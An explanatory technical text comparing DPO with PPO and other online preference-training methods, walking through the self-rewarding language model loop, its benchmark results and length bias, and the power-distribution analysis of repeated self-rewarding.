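DPO and RLHF have the same optimum under the assumptions of the derivation, but real training runs don't reach it. Experiments are needed to tell which method gets closer, and later studies have largely overturned the initial finding.

### The first experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks. In the simplest one, GPT-2 Large was trained to continue the openings of film reviews so that the reviews were positive. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs, so its score could serve as the true reward. The researchers ran training 22 times with different methods and penalty settings. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on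 the true reward instead of a learned one.

This result shows that the PPO runs were poorly optimised. They were trained on the true reward, and no policy can achieve a higher reward than the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective at the same divergence. Another policy could therefore beat PPO at that divergence only if PPO had not reached the exact solution.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always chooses the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, PPO's summaries got much worse, while DPO's declined less. On news articles, which neither policy was trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

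Human raters also compared the two policies' summaries directly and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. On the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when prompted to judge only which was better, and 54% when prompted to judge which was more concise as well. The main results used the second prompt because GPT-4's choices with it were closer to people's.

The third task, dialogue, had no working PPO baseline. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model, but it did not beat an untuned model of 2.8 billion parameters with any prompt or temperature they tried. They instead compared DPO with sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, and DPO did about as well or better. The experiments showed that DPO could compete with the PPO implementations then available to academics, on models of up to 6 billion parameters and mostly with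 GPT-4 as the judge.

### Better-tuned PPO

By 2024, DPO was behind many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude had come from training with a reward model. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether PPO had simply been badly tuned. On APPS, a set of programming problems, they trained Code Llama 34B with the problems' test cases as the reward. The table gives the share of introductory problems for which at least one of five programs passed:

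| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 |
| PPO with normalised advantages | 38.1 |
| The same with larger batches | 42.3 |
| The same with a moving reference model | 44.4 |

An advantage is the reward an answer received minus the reward the value model predicted. Normalising puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale. A moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point.

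These three changes raised PPO's score by 26 points, far more than the 10 points that separated the best PPO run from iterative DPO. A researcher who stopped after the first PPO run would have concluded that DPO was much better. DPO might also have scored higher with more tuning, because Xu and colleagues concentrated on PPO's settings and mainly varied the data for DPO. Model size also mattered. With the 7B version of Code Llama, PPO did slightly worse than supervised training alone.

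On CodeContests, a harder programming benchmark, supervised training scored 15.2%, PPO 22.4% and iterative DPO 3.2%. Ordinary DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, scored zero and produced meaningless fragments of code. These failures would fit likelihood displacement, which does the most harm when few answers are correct.

Their safety experiment also shows how the training data affects DPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset in which people had labelled answers for helpfulness and safety, with safety taking priority. After ordinary DPO, 55.4% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. First fine-tuning the reference model on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. Iterative DPO, which uses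 fresh answers labelled by a reward model, reached 86.7% in its first round and 99.7% in its second.

So better data closed the safety gap without a change of loss, but it didn't close the helpfulness gap. From the same starting model, PPO scored 4.47 on the dataset's helpfulness measure and four rounds of iterative DPO scored −2.96. In a separate dialogue test, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to ordinary DPO's by 42% to 30%, with the rest ties. It preferred PPO's answers to iterative DPO's by 36% to 28%.

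In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference. They started from Tülu 2 13B and gave both methods the same labelled pairs and prompts from each of five datasets. PPO's average across 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's with every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. PPO models were more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain there.

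The choice of dataset mattered far more. Models trained with DPO on 14 different datasets had average scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0, while the supervised model they started from scored 56.8. This supports Lambert's claim that the data matter more than the algorithm, which the comparisons of DPO-style losses hadn't tested. A better reward model helped less than expected. Increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's score on GSM8K from 53% to 58%, but raised PPO's overall average by only 0.6 points.

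Both methods used the same labels, but only PPO trained on newly generated answers. The 0.7-point difference therefore reflects both the different algorithm and the newer data.

### Separating the loss from fresh data

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the two effects separately. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest weights to the model that generated the answers. Offline DPO used only the original model's answers. Online DPO updated the generator after every training step, and semi-online DPO updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also trained a model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), by then a common choice for training reasoning models.

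GRPO is related to PPO but has no value model. It samples a group of $N$ answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x, y_j).$$

If two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. Training raises or lowers an answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on training.

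With freshly sampled answers, GRPO is closer to DPO than it looks. Take a group of two, one correct and one wrong. The advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, so apart from the KL penalty the update follows

$$\tfrac12\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

This has the same direction as the DPO update, but with a constant weight of one half instead of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. A constant weight caused the early version of DPO to degenerate on fixed pairs. Online sampling reduces that risk because an answer that has become very unlikely is rarely sampled again, so its probability is rarely pushed down further.

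For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. For general chat, a reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the best and worst. These are the results, with GPT-4o as the judge of the two chat benchmarks:

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
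| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online DPO added 5.0 points on MATH-500 (a set of 500 problems from MATH), 23.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Moving from online DPO to GRPO changed the scores by −0.6, −3.7 and +3.9 respectively. Fresh data had a large effect on every test, while changing the algorithm had a smaller effect that raised some scores and lowered others.

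The generator could lag behind the model being trained. On mathematics, updating it every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, and developers can generate all the answers for those 100 steps in parallel. On chat, training was too unstable when the generator was updated every 100 steps. The chat training set had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 steps covered all of them.

The comparison has some weaknesses. It used only one starting model, and some runs updated the reference model along with the generator while others kept it fixed. The chat reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and the online runs' answers grew longer, although the researchers chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted score. Online DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly, and on mathematics the answers could collapse to very short ones if the reference model stayed fixed. Adding a supervised term brought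 no benefit, apparently because the chosen answers weren't losing much probability.

In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, the source of the reward mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both tasks at once gave 57.3 on MATH-500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to or better than training on each alone. Training on mathematics first and then chat raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 78.8, but MATH-500 dropped to 33.3. Training on chat first gave 71.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 54.7 on MATH-500.

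### Why fresh answers help

In those experiments, a checker or a separately trained reward model scored each new answer, so the later pairs contained new information. The benefit of fresh answers is harder to explain when the reward model was trained on the same preference pairs as DPO, because it can't contain more information about people's preferences than those pairs do, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements.

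Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, studied this case. They fine-tuned Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, then compared offline and online DPO using the same loss and settings. Offline DPO trained on human-labelled pairs. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on those pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model, then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy and paired the best with the worst. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap barely changed when they used less human data. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

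In theory, exact training should give the same policy either way, as in Shi and colleagues' case where the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference:

- **A stronger KL penalty.** Online methods might keep the policy closer to the reference model, but both arms used the same DPO regularisation.
- **Easier optimisation.** Extra samples might make a good policy easier to find, even if they add no information. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed the win rate.
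- **More varied data.** Reward models might make better use of answers from many sources. But online DPO still improved the offline policy when all the training pairs came from a single model.
- **Better generalisation.** Separate reward models did rank held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, and they were better at picking the best of several new summaries. This describes the advantage but doesn't say where it comes from.

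Their explanation is that judging an answer can be easier to learn than writing one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction. Many policies fit the same set of preference pairs, and offline DPO has to search all of them. If training a reward model tends to find a simple rule that fits the pairs, reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple rule. This smaller search would produce a better policy from the same data. Direct training restricted to those policies would in theory give the same result, but the only known way to impose the restriction is to train a reward model first.

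This is compatible with Shi and colleagues' point that a policy has to learn token-by-token values, which can be complicated even when the reward is simple. It also fits the finding that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one as large as the policy.

If this explanation is right, the gap should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and online DPO improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. Anyone who could judge these summaries perfectly would have to know the reference, and could then simply copy it. Online DPO did not improve results on this task.

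Both results match the prediction, but the second has another possible explanation. A reward model that hasn't seen the reference can't predict ROUGE-L well, so its labels for new summaries may have been too poor to help. The two-word task may also have left little room for improvement. All these experiments were on summarisation, and GPT-4o judged the results of most of them. The results so far are consistent with the hypothesis, but they don't rule out a contribution from the other factors.

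Coverage is one of those factors, but *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports that neither coverage nor the quality of offline data could convincingly explain the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two answers was preferred, but worse at writing good answers.

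### Where developers use DPO

Early open models that used DPO include Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct, according to Ivison and colleagues. In newer recipes, DPO often comes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The best-documented example is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2)'s family of open models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). The last stage of their training is mainly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks a mathematical answer, runs code against tests or confirms that the output meets the constraints in the prompt. Ai2 also included general chat in this stage, where an LLM judge supplied the reward.

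Ai2 trained its 7B reasoning model with and without each stage. The figures are averages over ten benchmarks, from a single run:

| | Without RLVR | With RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| With DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points after supervised fine-tuning, slightly more than RLVR did. It still added 2.2 points when RLVR followed, so the two stages didn't simply produce the same improvement. DPO also made the model more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. This matters for RLVR, which can only reinforce a correct solution if the model sometimes produces one.

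The table doesn't compare DPO and reinforcement learning fairly, because the two stages used different data. The DPO stage used Ai2's pairs of strong and weak Qwen answers. On an earlier checkpoint, further supervised training on the strong answers lowered the average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

The average hides large differences between skills. These are results for two 32B models, one that reasons at length before answering (Think) and one that answers directly (Instruct):

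| Model and benchmark | Supervised | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| Think, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Think, IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| Think, AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Instruct, AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Instruct, IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
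| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO produced most of the Think model's improvement in programming. Both models' chat scores peaked after DPO, then fell part of the way back during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did much more than DPO to improve the Instruct model's mathematics and the Think model's ability to follow precise instructions, which DPO had slightly reduced. When Ai2 extended the Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its chat score fell to 69.1, its level before DPO.

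Another reason to do DPO first is that it takes less compute. In the reinforcement-learning stage for the 32B Think model, Ai2 used 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to train on them, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. The DPO stage made one pass over fixed pairs. Ai2 also left the KL penalty out of the reinforcement-learning stage and found no loss of stability. Without the penalty, that stage no longer optimises the objective from which DPO was derived.

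This sequence is not standard. When *Olmo 3* appeared in December 2025, most open developers of reasoning models had left out preference training. OpenThinker 3 used only supervised fine-tuning, while Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 used supervised fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning. Ai2 had already placed DPO before RLVR in its previous model family, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). For that family's 32B model, the team tried five learning rates for DPO and chose $2 \times 10^{-6}$, twice Rafailov and colleagues' default.

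Outsiders can study DPO's contribution only when developers release checkpoints from before and after the DPO stage. *What a Weight Update Buys* (October 2026) used such checkpoints to compare the effects of different training stages. It could examine DPO separately in OLMo 2 and Zephyr, but in SmolLM 2 it had to treat supervised fine-tuning and DPO as a single change. Outsiders usually can't tell whether closed commercial models were trained with DPO, so its share of current training is unknown.

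Even Ai2's public training records are incomplete. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the supervised, DPO and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2 with Ai2's published scripts, but the logged settings and exact code version of the original reinforcement-learning runs weren't public. Ai2's experiment names gave learning rates of $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $9 \times 10^{-7}$, while the published commands used $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so the researchers had to choose one.

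## The self-rewarding loop, step by step

In self-rewarding training, the model that writes the answers also judges which of them are better. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, introduced the method. It is a form of iterative DPO in which the model being trained scores each round's answers, instead of the fixed reward model that Xu and colleagues had used.

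Yuan and colleagues argued that a frozen reward model limits training because it can't improve without more human comparisons. Judging an answer, however, can be written as a prompt, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at judging and produce better labels for the next round. They hoped this would eventually allow better feedback than people can give, but they tested only whether answering and judging both improve over a few rounds.

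### The seed data

The researchers started with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model without any fine-tuning. To teach it to answer requests, they took 3,200 examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They used only the first turn of English conversations, with the answers that people had ranked highest. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples alone produced the baseline model.

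The judging examples took more work because Open Assistant contains people's rankings of several answers to the same prompt, but not the written assessments that a judge has to produce. Yuan and colleagues had the baseline write these assessments, each a short justification followed by a score, and kept them only if the scores put the answers in the same order as people had. Because so many answers scored 4, they also discarded some of the examples with that score. This left 1,630 judging examples for training and 541 for testing.

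Supervised fine-tuning on both sets turned the pretrained model, M0, into M1. The judging examples didn't make M1 worse at ordinary requests. In comparisons with the baseline, GPT-4 preferred M1's answers 30.5% of the time and the baseline's 30.9%.

### The judging prompt

The judge gives each answer a total out of 5, adding a point for each of these criteria:

- **Relevance:** the answer contains some information related to the question, even if it is incomplete.
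- **Coverage:** it deals with a substantial part of the question.
- **Usefulness:** it answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
- **Clarity:** it reads like a direct, comprehensive and well-organised reply from an AI assistant.
- **Expertise:** it fits the question closely and shows expert knowledge, with nothing superfluous.

The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words, then states the total score. In one training example, the answer to "Who are you?" comes from someone who admits to being a human pretending to be an assistant. The answer gets 1 point out of 5, which it earns for relevance.

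The wording of this prompt made a large difference. Yuan and colleagues first tried an older prompt that asked the judge to choose one of five described quality levels. With that prompt, the baseline ordered only 26.6% of test pairs as people did, compared with 65.1% with the additive prompt. Its scores also correlated negatively with people's rankings, which is worse than guessing. The researchers think the additive version works better because the model can check one aspect of an answer at a time.

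None of the five criteria explicitly requires the answer to be correct. The criteria on usefulness and expertise suggest that it should be, but a confident, well-organised answer with a mistake could still get full marks.

### One round

Each round starts with a batch of new prompts. Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's own assistant version of the model, wrote them in advance from eight examples at a time, six from the seed data and two that it had generated earlier. Filters removed prompts that were too similar to existing ones. The model being trained then does everything else:

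```
model = M1     # after supervised fine-tuning on the seed data

for each round:
    reference = copy(model)            # probably; see below
    pairs = []
    for each unseen prompt x:
        answers = sample(model, x, 4)
        for each answer y:
            score[y] = average of 3 judgements of y by model
        if highest score > lowest score:
            pairs.add(x, highest-scoring answer, lowest-scoring answer)
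    model = train_DPO(model, reference, pairs, beta = 0.1)
```

This is how the roles were divided:

| | Seed stage | First DPO round | Second DPO round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | M0 | M1 | M2 |
| Source of prompts | People | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Llama 2-Chat 70B |
| Source of answers | People | M1 | M2 |
| Judge | People, with the baseline | M1 | M2 |
| Reference model | None | Probably M1 | Probably M2 |
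| Training data | 4,830 examples | 3,964 pairs | 6,942 pairs |
| Resulting model | M1 | M2 | M3 |

Yuan and colleagues count the seed stage as their first iteration, so only two of their three iterations use DPO. Each DPO round continued from the previous model's weights, unlike the second round in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

Yuan and colleagues don't say which model they used as the reference in the DPO loss. It was most likely the model at the start of each round. Pang and colleagues, whose team shared five members with Yuan's, used that model in their work on mathematics problems. They list three differences between their procedure and self-rewarding training, and the choice of reference isn't one of them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice in its theoretical version of the loop. If Yuan and colleagues did too, drift from M1 can accumulate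 over the rounds.

The second round had more pairs because it used more prompts. Yuan and colleagues report using about 5,000 prompts in the first round, to save time, and 15,000 in the second. About 79% of the prompts in the first round therefore produced a pair, but only 46% in the second. They don't comment on the drop. The only pairs they describe discarding are ties, so M2 probably gave all four answers the same score much more often than M1 did. Its answers may have become more alike, or more of them may have received the top score.

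The learning rate fell from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, and each batch held 16 pairs. To decide when to stop, the researchers saved the model every 200 steps and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare its answers on 253 prompts with those from the previous save. One pass over the first round's data takes only about 250 steps.

So the loop wasn't entirely closed. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human preference labels, supplied the topics, and Claude 2 helped select the final weights. Using Llama 2-Chat was mainly a convenience. When the researchers tested whether M1, M2 and M3 could write prompts from 30 sets of examples, all three produced usable ones every time, although M2 and M3 tended to answer them too.

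### One prompt through a round

Take a prompt from the first round, which asked for tips on taking better photos with a smartphone. M1 writes four answers and judges each of them three times. The scores here are invented:

| Answer | Three judgements | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| D | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |

C becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one. A and B are no longer needed. The DPO loss doesn't use the scores, so this pair counts as much as one with scores of 5 and 0.

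DPO then trains M1 on this pair and the pairs from the other prompts. The resulting model, M2, writes and judges the answers in the next round.

The paper includes the actual pair for this prompt, and neither answer seems clearly better. Both give the same eight tips, with two in a different order, and are about equally long. The chosen answer names three photo-editing apps and ends with general encouragement. The rejected answer suggests using a lamp indoors and explains what editing can adjust.

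Pairs like this arise because the method always takes the highest and lowest scores. Suppose four answers are equally good and each judgement is a 4 or a 5 with equal probability. All four averages would match only 4% of the time, so 96% of such prompts would still produce a pair labelled by chance. With a single judgement per answer, 87.5% would. Averaging makes each score more reliable, but it also makes exact ties rarer, so fewer meaningless pairs are discarded. Training on two such similar answers also risks likelihood displacement.

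### Better answers and longer ones

The main results come from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own, and from MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10:

| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | – | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 | 22.97 |
| Average answer length (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – |
| MT-Bench overall | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 | – |
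| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 | – |
| MT-Bench, other subjects | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 | – |

On 256 other prompts, GPT-4 preferred M2's answers to M1's by 55.5% to 11.7%, and M3's to M2's by 47.7% to 12.5%. The rest were ties, including every case where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped order.

Yuan and colleagues added a third DPO round, which produces M4, in the version published in July 2024. The gain shrank to 2.5 percentage points, from 5.4 and 5.1 in the earlier rounds, and they expect no improvement from further rounds.

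M3's answers averaged roughly 400 words, 2.3 times as long as M1's, which makes the win rates difficult to interpret. GPT-4 had sorted the AlpacaEval prompts by how long a good answer should be, and it classified 96% of them as needing a paragraph or less.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much length alone can change the score. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when they added an instruction to the prompt to be concise, and 64.3% when they added one to give as much detail as possible.

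This undermines the claim that M3 outperformed the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was based on win rates of 20.4% for M3 and 15.8% for GPT-4. When Dubois and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt asking that version of GPT-4 for more detail, its win rate rose to 23.2%, higher than M3's.

They corrected for this by predicting the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression that has separate terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this adjustment, the June 2023 GPT-4 had a win rate of 30.2%. Yuan and colleagues don't give adjusted figures for their models.

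Length probably doesn't explain all the gains from self-rewarding training. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a version of the loop that chooses the shorter answer when two scores are close. This version raised the adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.9% to 35.5%. But that model was newer and had already been through preference training, so the result can't show how much of M3's improvement was due to length.

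Yuan and colleagues also checked GPT-4's verdicts against human judgement. For 50 of the prompts, three of them compared each model's answer with the baseline's without knowing which was which, and they took the majority vote. Later models had a larger advantage over the baseline, as in GPT-4's evaluation. With only 50 prompts, however, a win rate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Length also influences human judgements, so this check can't show whether the later models' answers were better or just longer.

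### Whether the judge improved

The more unusual claim is that the model also became a better judge. Yuan and colleagues tested this on Open Assistant answers that they had kept out of training:

| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order as people's (%) | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Entire ranking the same as people's (%) | 10.1 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first (%) | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
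| Spearman rank correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy, 13.6 points, came from supervised training on the judging examples, which were based on human rankings. The two rounds of DPO together added 3.0 points, even though the new pairs contained ordinary requests and no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general.

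The increase is small compared with the uncertainty. The test set had 541 answers, an average of 2.85 per prompt, which suggests about 190 prompts and 500 pairs. Each accuracy figure would then have a standard error of nearly 2 points. However, all five measures rose between M1 and M3.

The accuracy figures also look better than the other figures in the table. If a judge put 81.7% of all pairs in the right order and the rest in the wrong order, its Kendall correlation would be about 0.63, almost twice M3's. The most likely explanation is that the judge often gave two answers the same score, and that the researchers left those pairs out when calculating accuracy.

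The test used answers written by people, which vary widely in style and quality. In the loop, the judge chooses among four answers from one model, which may be as similar as the two lists of photography tips. The judge's accuracy on those answers is unknown.

Yuan and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement in judging helped the next round. That would require a second run in which M1 scored M2's answers, with everything else unchanged. Xu and colleagues had already seen gains from a second round with a fixed reward model, so M3's improvement over M2 could have come from fresh answers alone.

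"Self-Rewarding Language Models" also tests the loop without the judging examples. The baseline often failed to give a score in the required format, and when it succeeded, the score was usually 4. The same number of prompts therefore produced only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The models still improved on the baseline but ended up far behind M2 and M3. Since this run had about a seventh as many pairs as the main run in the first round, the comparison doesn't show whether its labels were worse.

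### Skills that improved little or declined

On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose for most kinds of request but not for mathematics and logical reasoning. On MT-Bench, M3 scored 3.50 in mathematics, up from the baseline's 3.00, but 4.80 in reasoning, down from 5.30. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. They think the lack of improvement in reasoning is partly due to the seed data, because Open Assistant contains few reasoning problems.

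The judge is another likely cause. To label two solutions to a mathematics problem, it has to determine which one is right, and Pang and colleagues note that this is known to be difficult for language models. They used an answer key instead.

Scores on most standard benchmarks fell slightly during the DPO rounds. The figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | Llama 2 70B | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
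| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.2 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 57.4 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8 | 50.7 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 25.3 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68.9 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

Seven of the nine benchmarks declined between M1 and M3, by 1.7 to 5.8 points, and neither of the other two gained a full point. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained. They point out that several of these tests, including ARC, only check which of the given options the model considers most probable, and the training isn't meant to change that. This doesn't apply to GSM8K or Natural Questions, where the model has to write the answer. The largest gain on GSM8K came before DPO, when the researchers added the judging examples to the seed data.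 Those examples contain written reasoning, which may have helped.

The researchers didn't evaluate safety, and none of the five judging criteria mentions harm. They suggest that a model could judge the safety of its own answers in the same way, and that later rounds might catch problems earlier ones missed. But the lack of safety testing is a serious gap, because Razin and colleagues found that DPO on a model's own answers can sharply reduce its refusals even when the training doesn't reward compliance.

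### Why pairs worked and good answers alone didn't

Yuan and colleagues also tried a simpler loop without rejected answers. They took 11,254 answers that the model had written and had itself scored 5 out of 5, added them to the seed data and repeated the supervised fine-tuning. This brought no improvement, even though it added nearly three times as many examples as the first DPO round had pairs. GPT-4 preferred the new model in 29% of comparisons and the baseline in 30%.

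One reason is that a model has little to learn from imitating itself. If the judge accepts an answer with probability $a(x,y)$, perfect imitation of the accepted answers gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\, a(x,y')}.$$

If half of the model's answers to a prompt score 5, training only on those answers can make any one of them at most twice as likely. DPO has no such limit when each pair has a single label. Training only on answers that scored 5 also favours easy prompts, where most answers are already good. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty affects both.

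Imitation also raises the probability of bad answers that resemble the good ones. Suppose the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. A small step that imitates the chosen answer raises its log-probability by 1 unit and the rejected answer's by 0.9, so the gap grows by only 0.1. A DPO step that changes the weights by the same amount raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's by about 0.22 each, so the gap grows by about 0.45. With the two lists of photography tips, imitation would mostly reinforce the advice they share, while DPO would concentrate on the differences.

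Pang and colleagues observed this effect when they fine-tuned Llama 2 70B Chat on correct solutions to GSM8K problems. The incorrect solutions also became more likely, and their likelihood stayed close to that of the correct ones. Accuracy was 65.2%, higher than after plain DPO but well below DPO with the supervised term. Rejected answers therefore helped there only when the loss also included the supervised term on the chosen answers. Yuan and colleagues used plain DPO and still saw gains, perhaps because most of their prompts had many acceptable answers.

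## What repeated self-rewarding converges to

The self-rewarding loop is hard to analyse with a prompted judge, because the scores depend on the wording of the prompt and change as the model trains. Theorists usually study a simpler reward, the log-probability that the model gives to an answer. The highest-scoring answer is then the one the model was already most likely to write, and a single formula gives the result of any number of rounds, provided each round is optimised exactly.

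### Rewarding the most likely answer

Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of a round, and let it also serve as the reference model. Putting the reward $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$ into the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Each round raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales the results to add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) calls the result a power distribution. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities:

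| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | <0.01 |

Answer A wins because it started with the highest probability, whether or not it is right. The order of the answers never changes, and two answers that start with equal probabilities stay equal.

The process also speeds up. After $T$ rounds the total power is $(1 + 1/\beta)^T$, because each round computes the reward from a policy that is already sharper. If the reward stayed fixed at $\log \pi_0$, each round would add only $1/\beta$, for a total power of $1 + T/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, three rounds give a power of 8, compared with 4 under the fixed reward.

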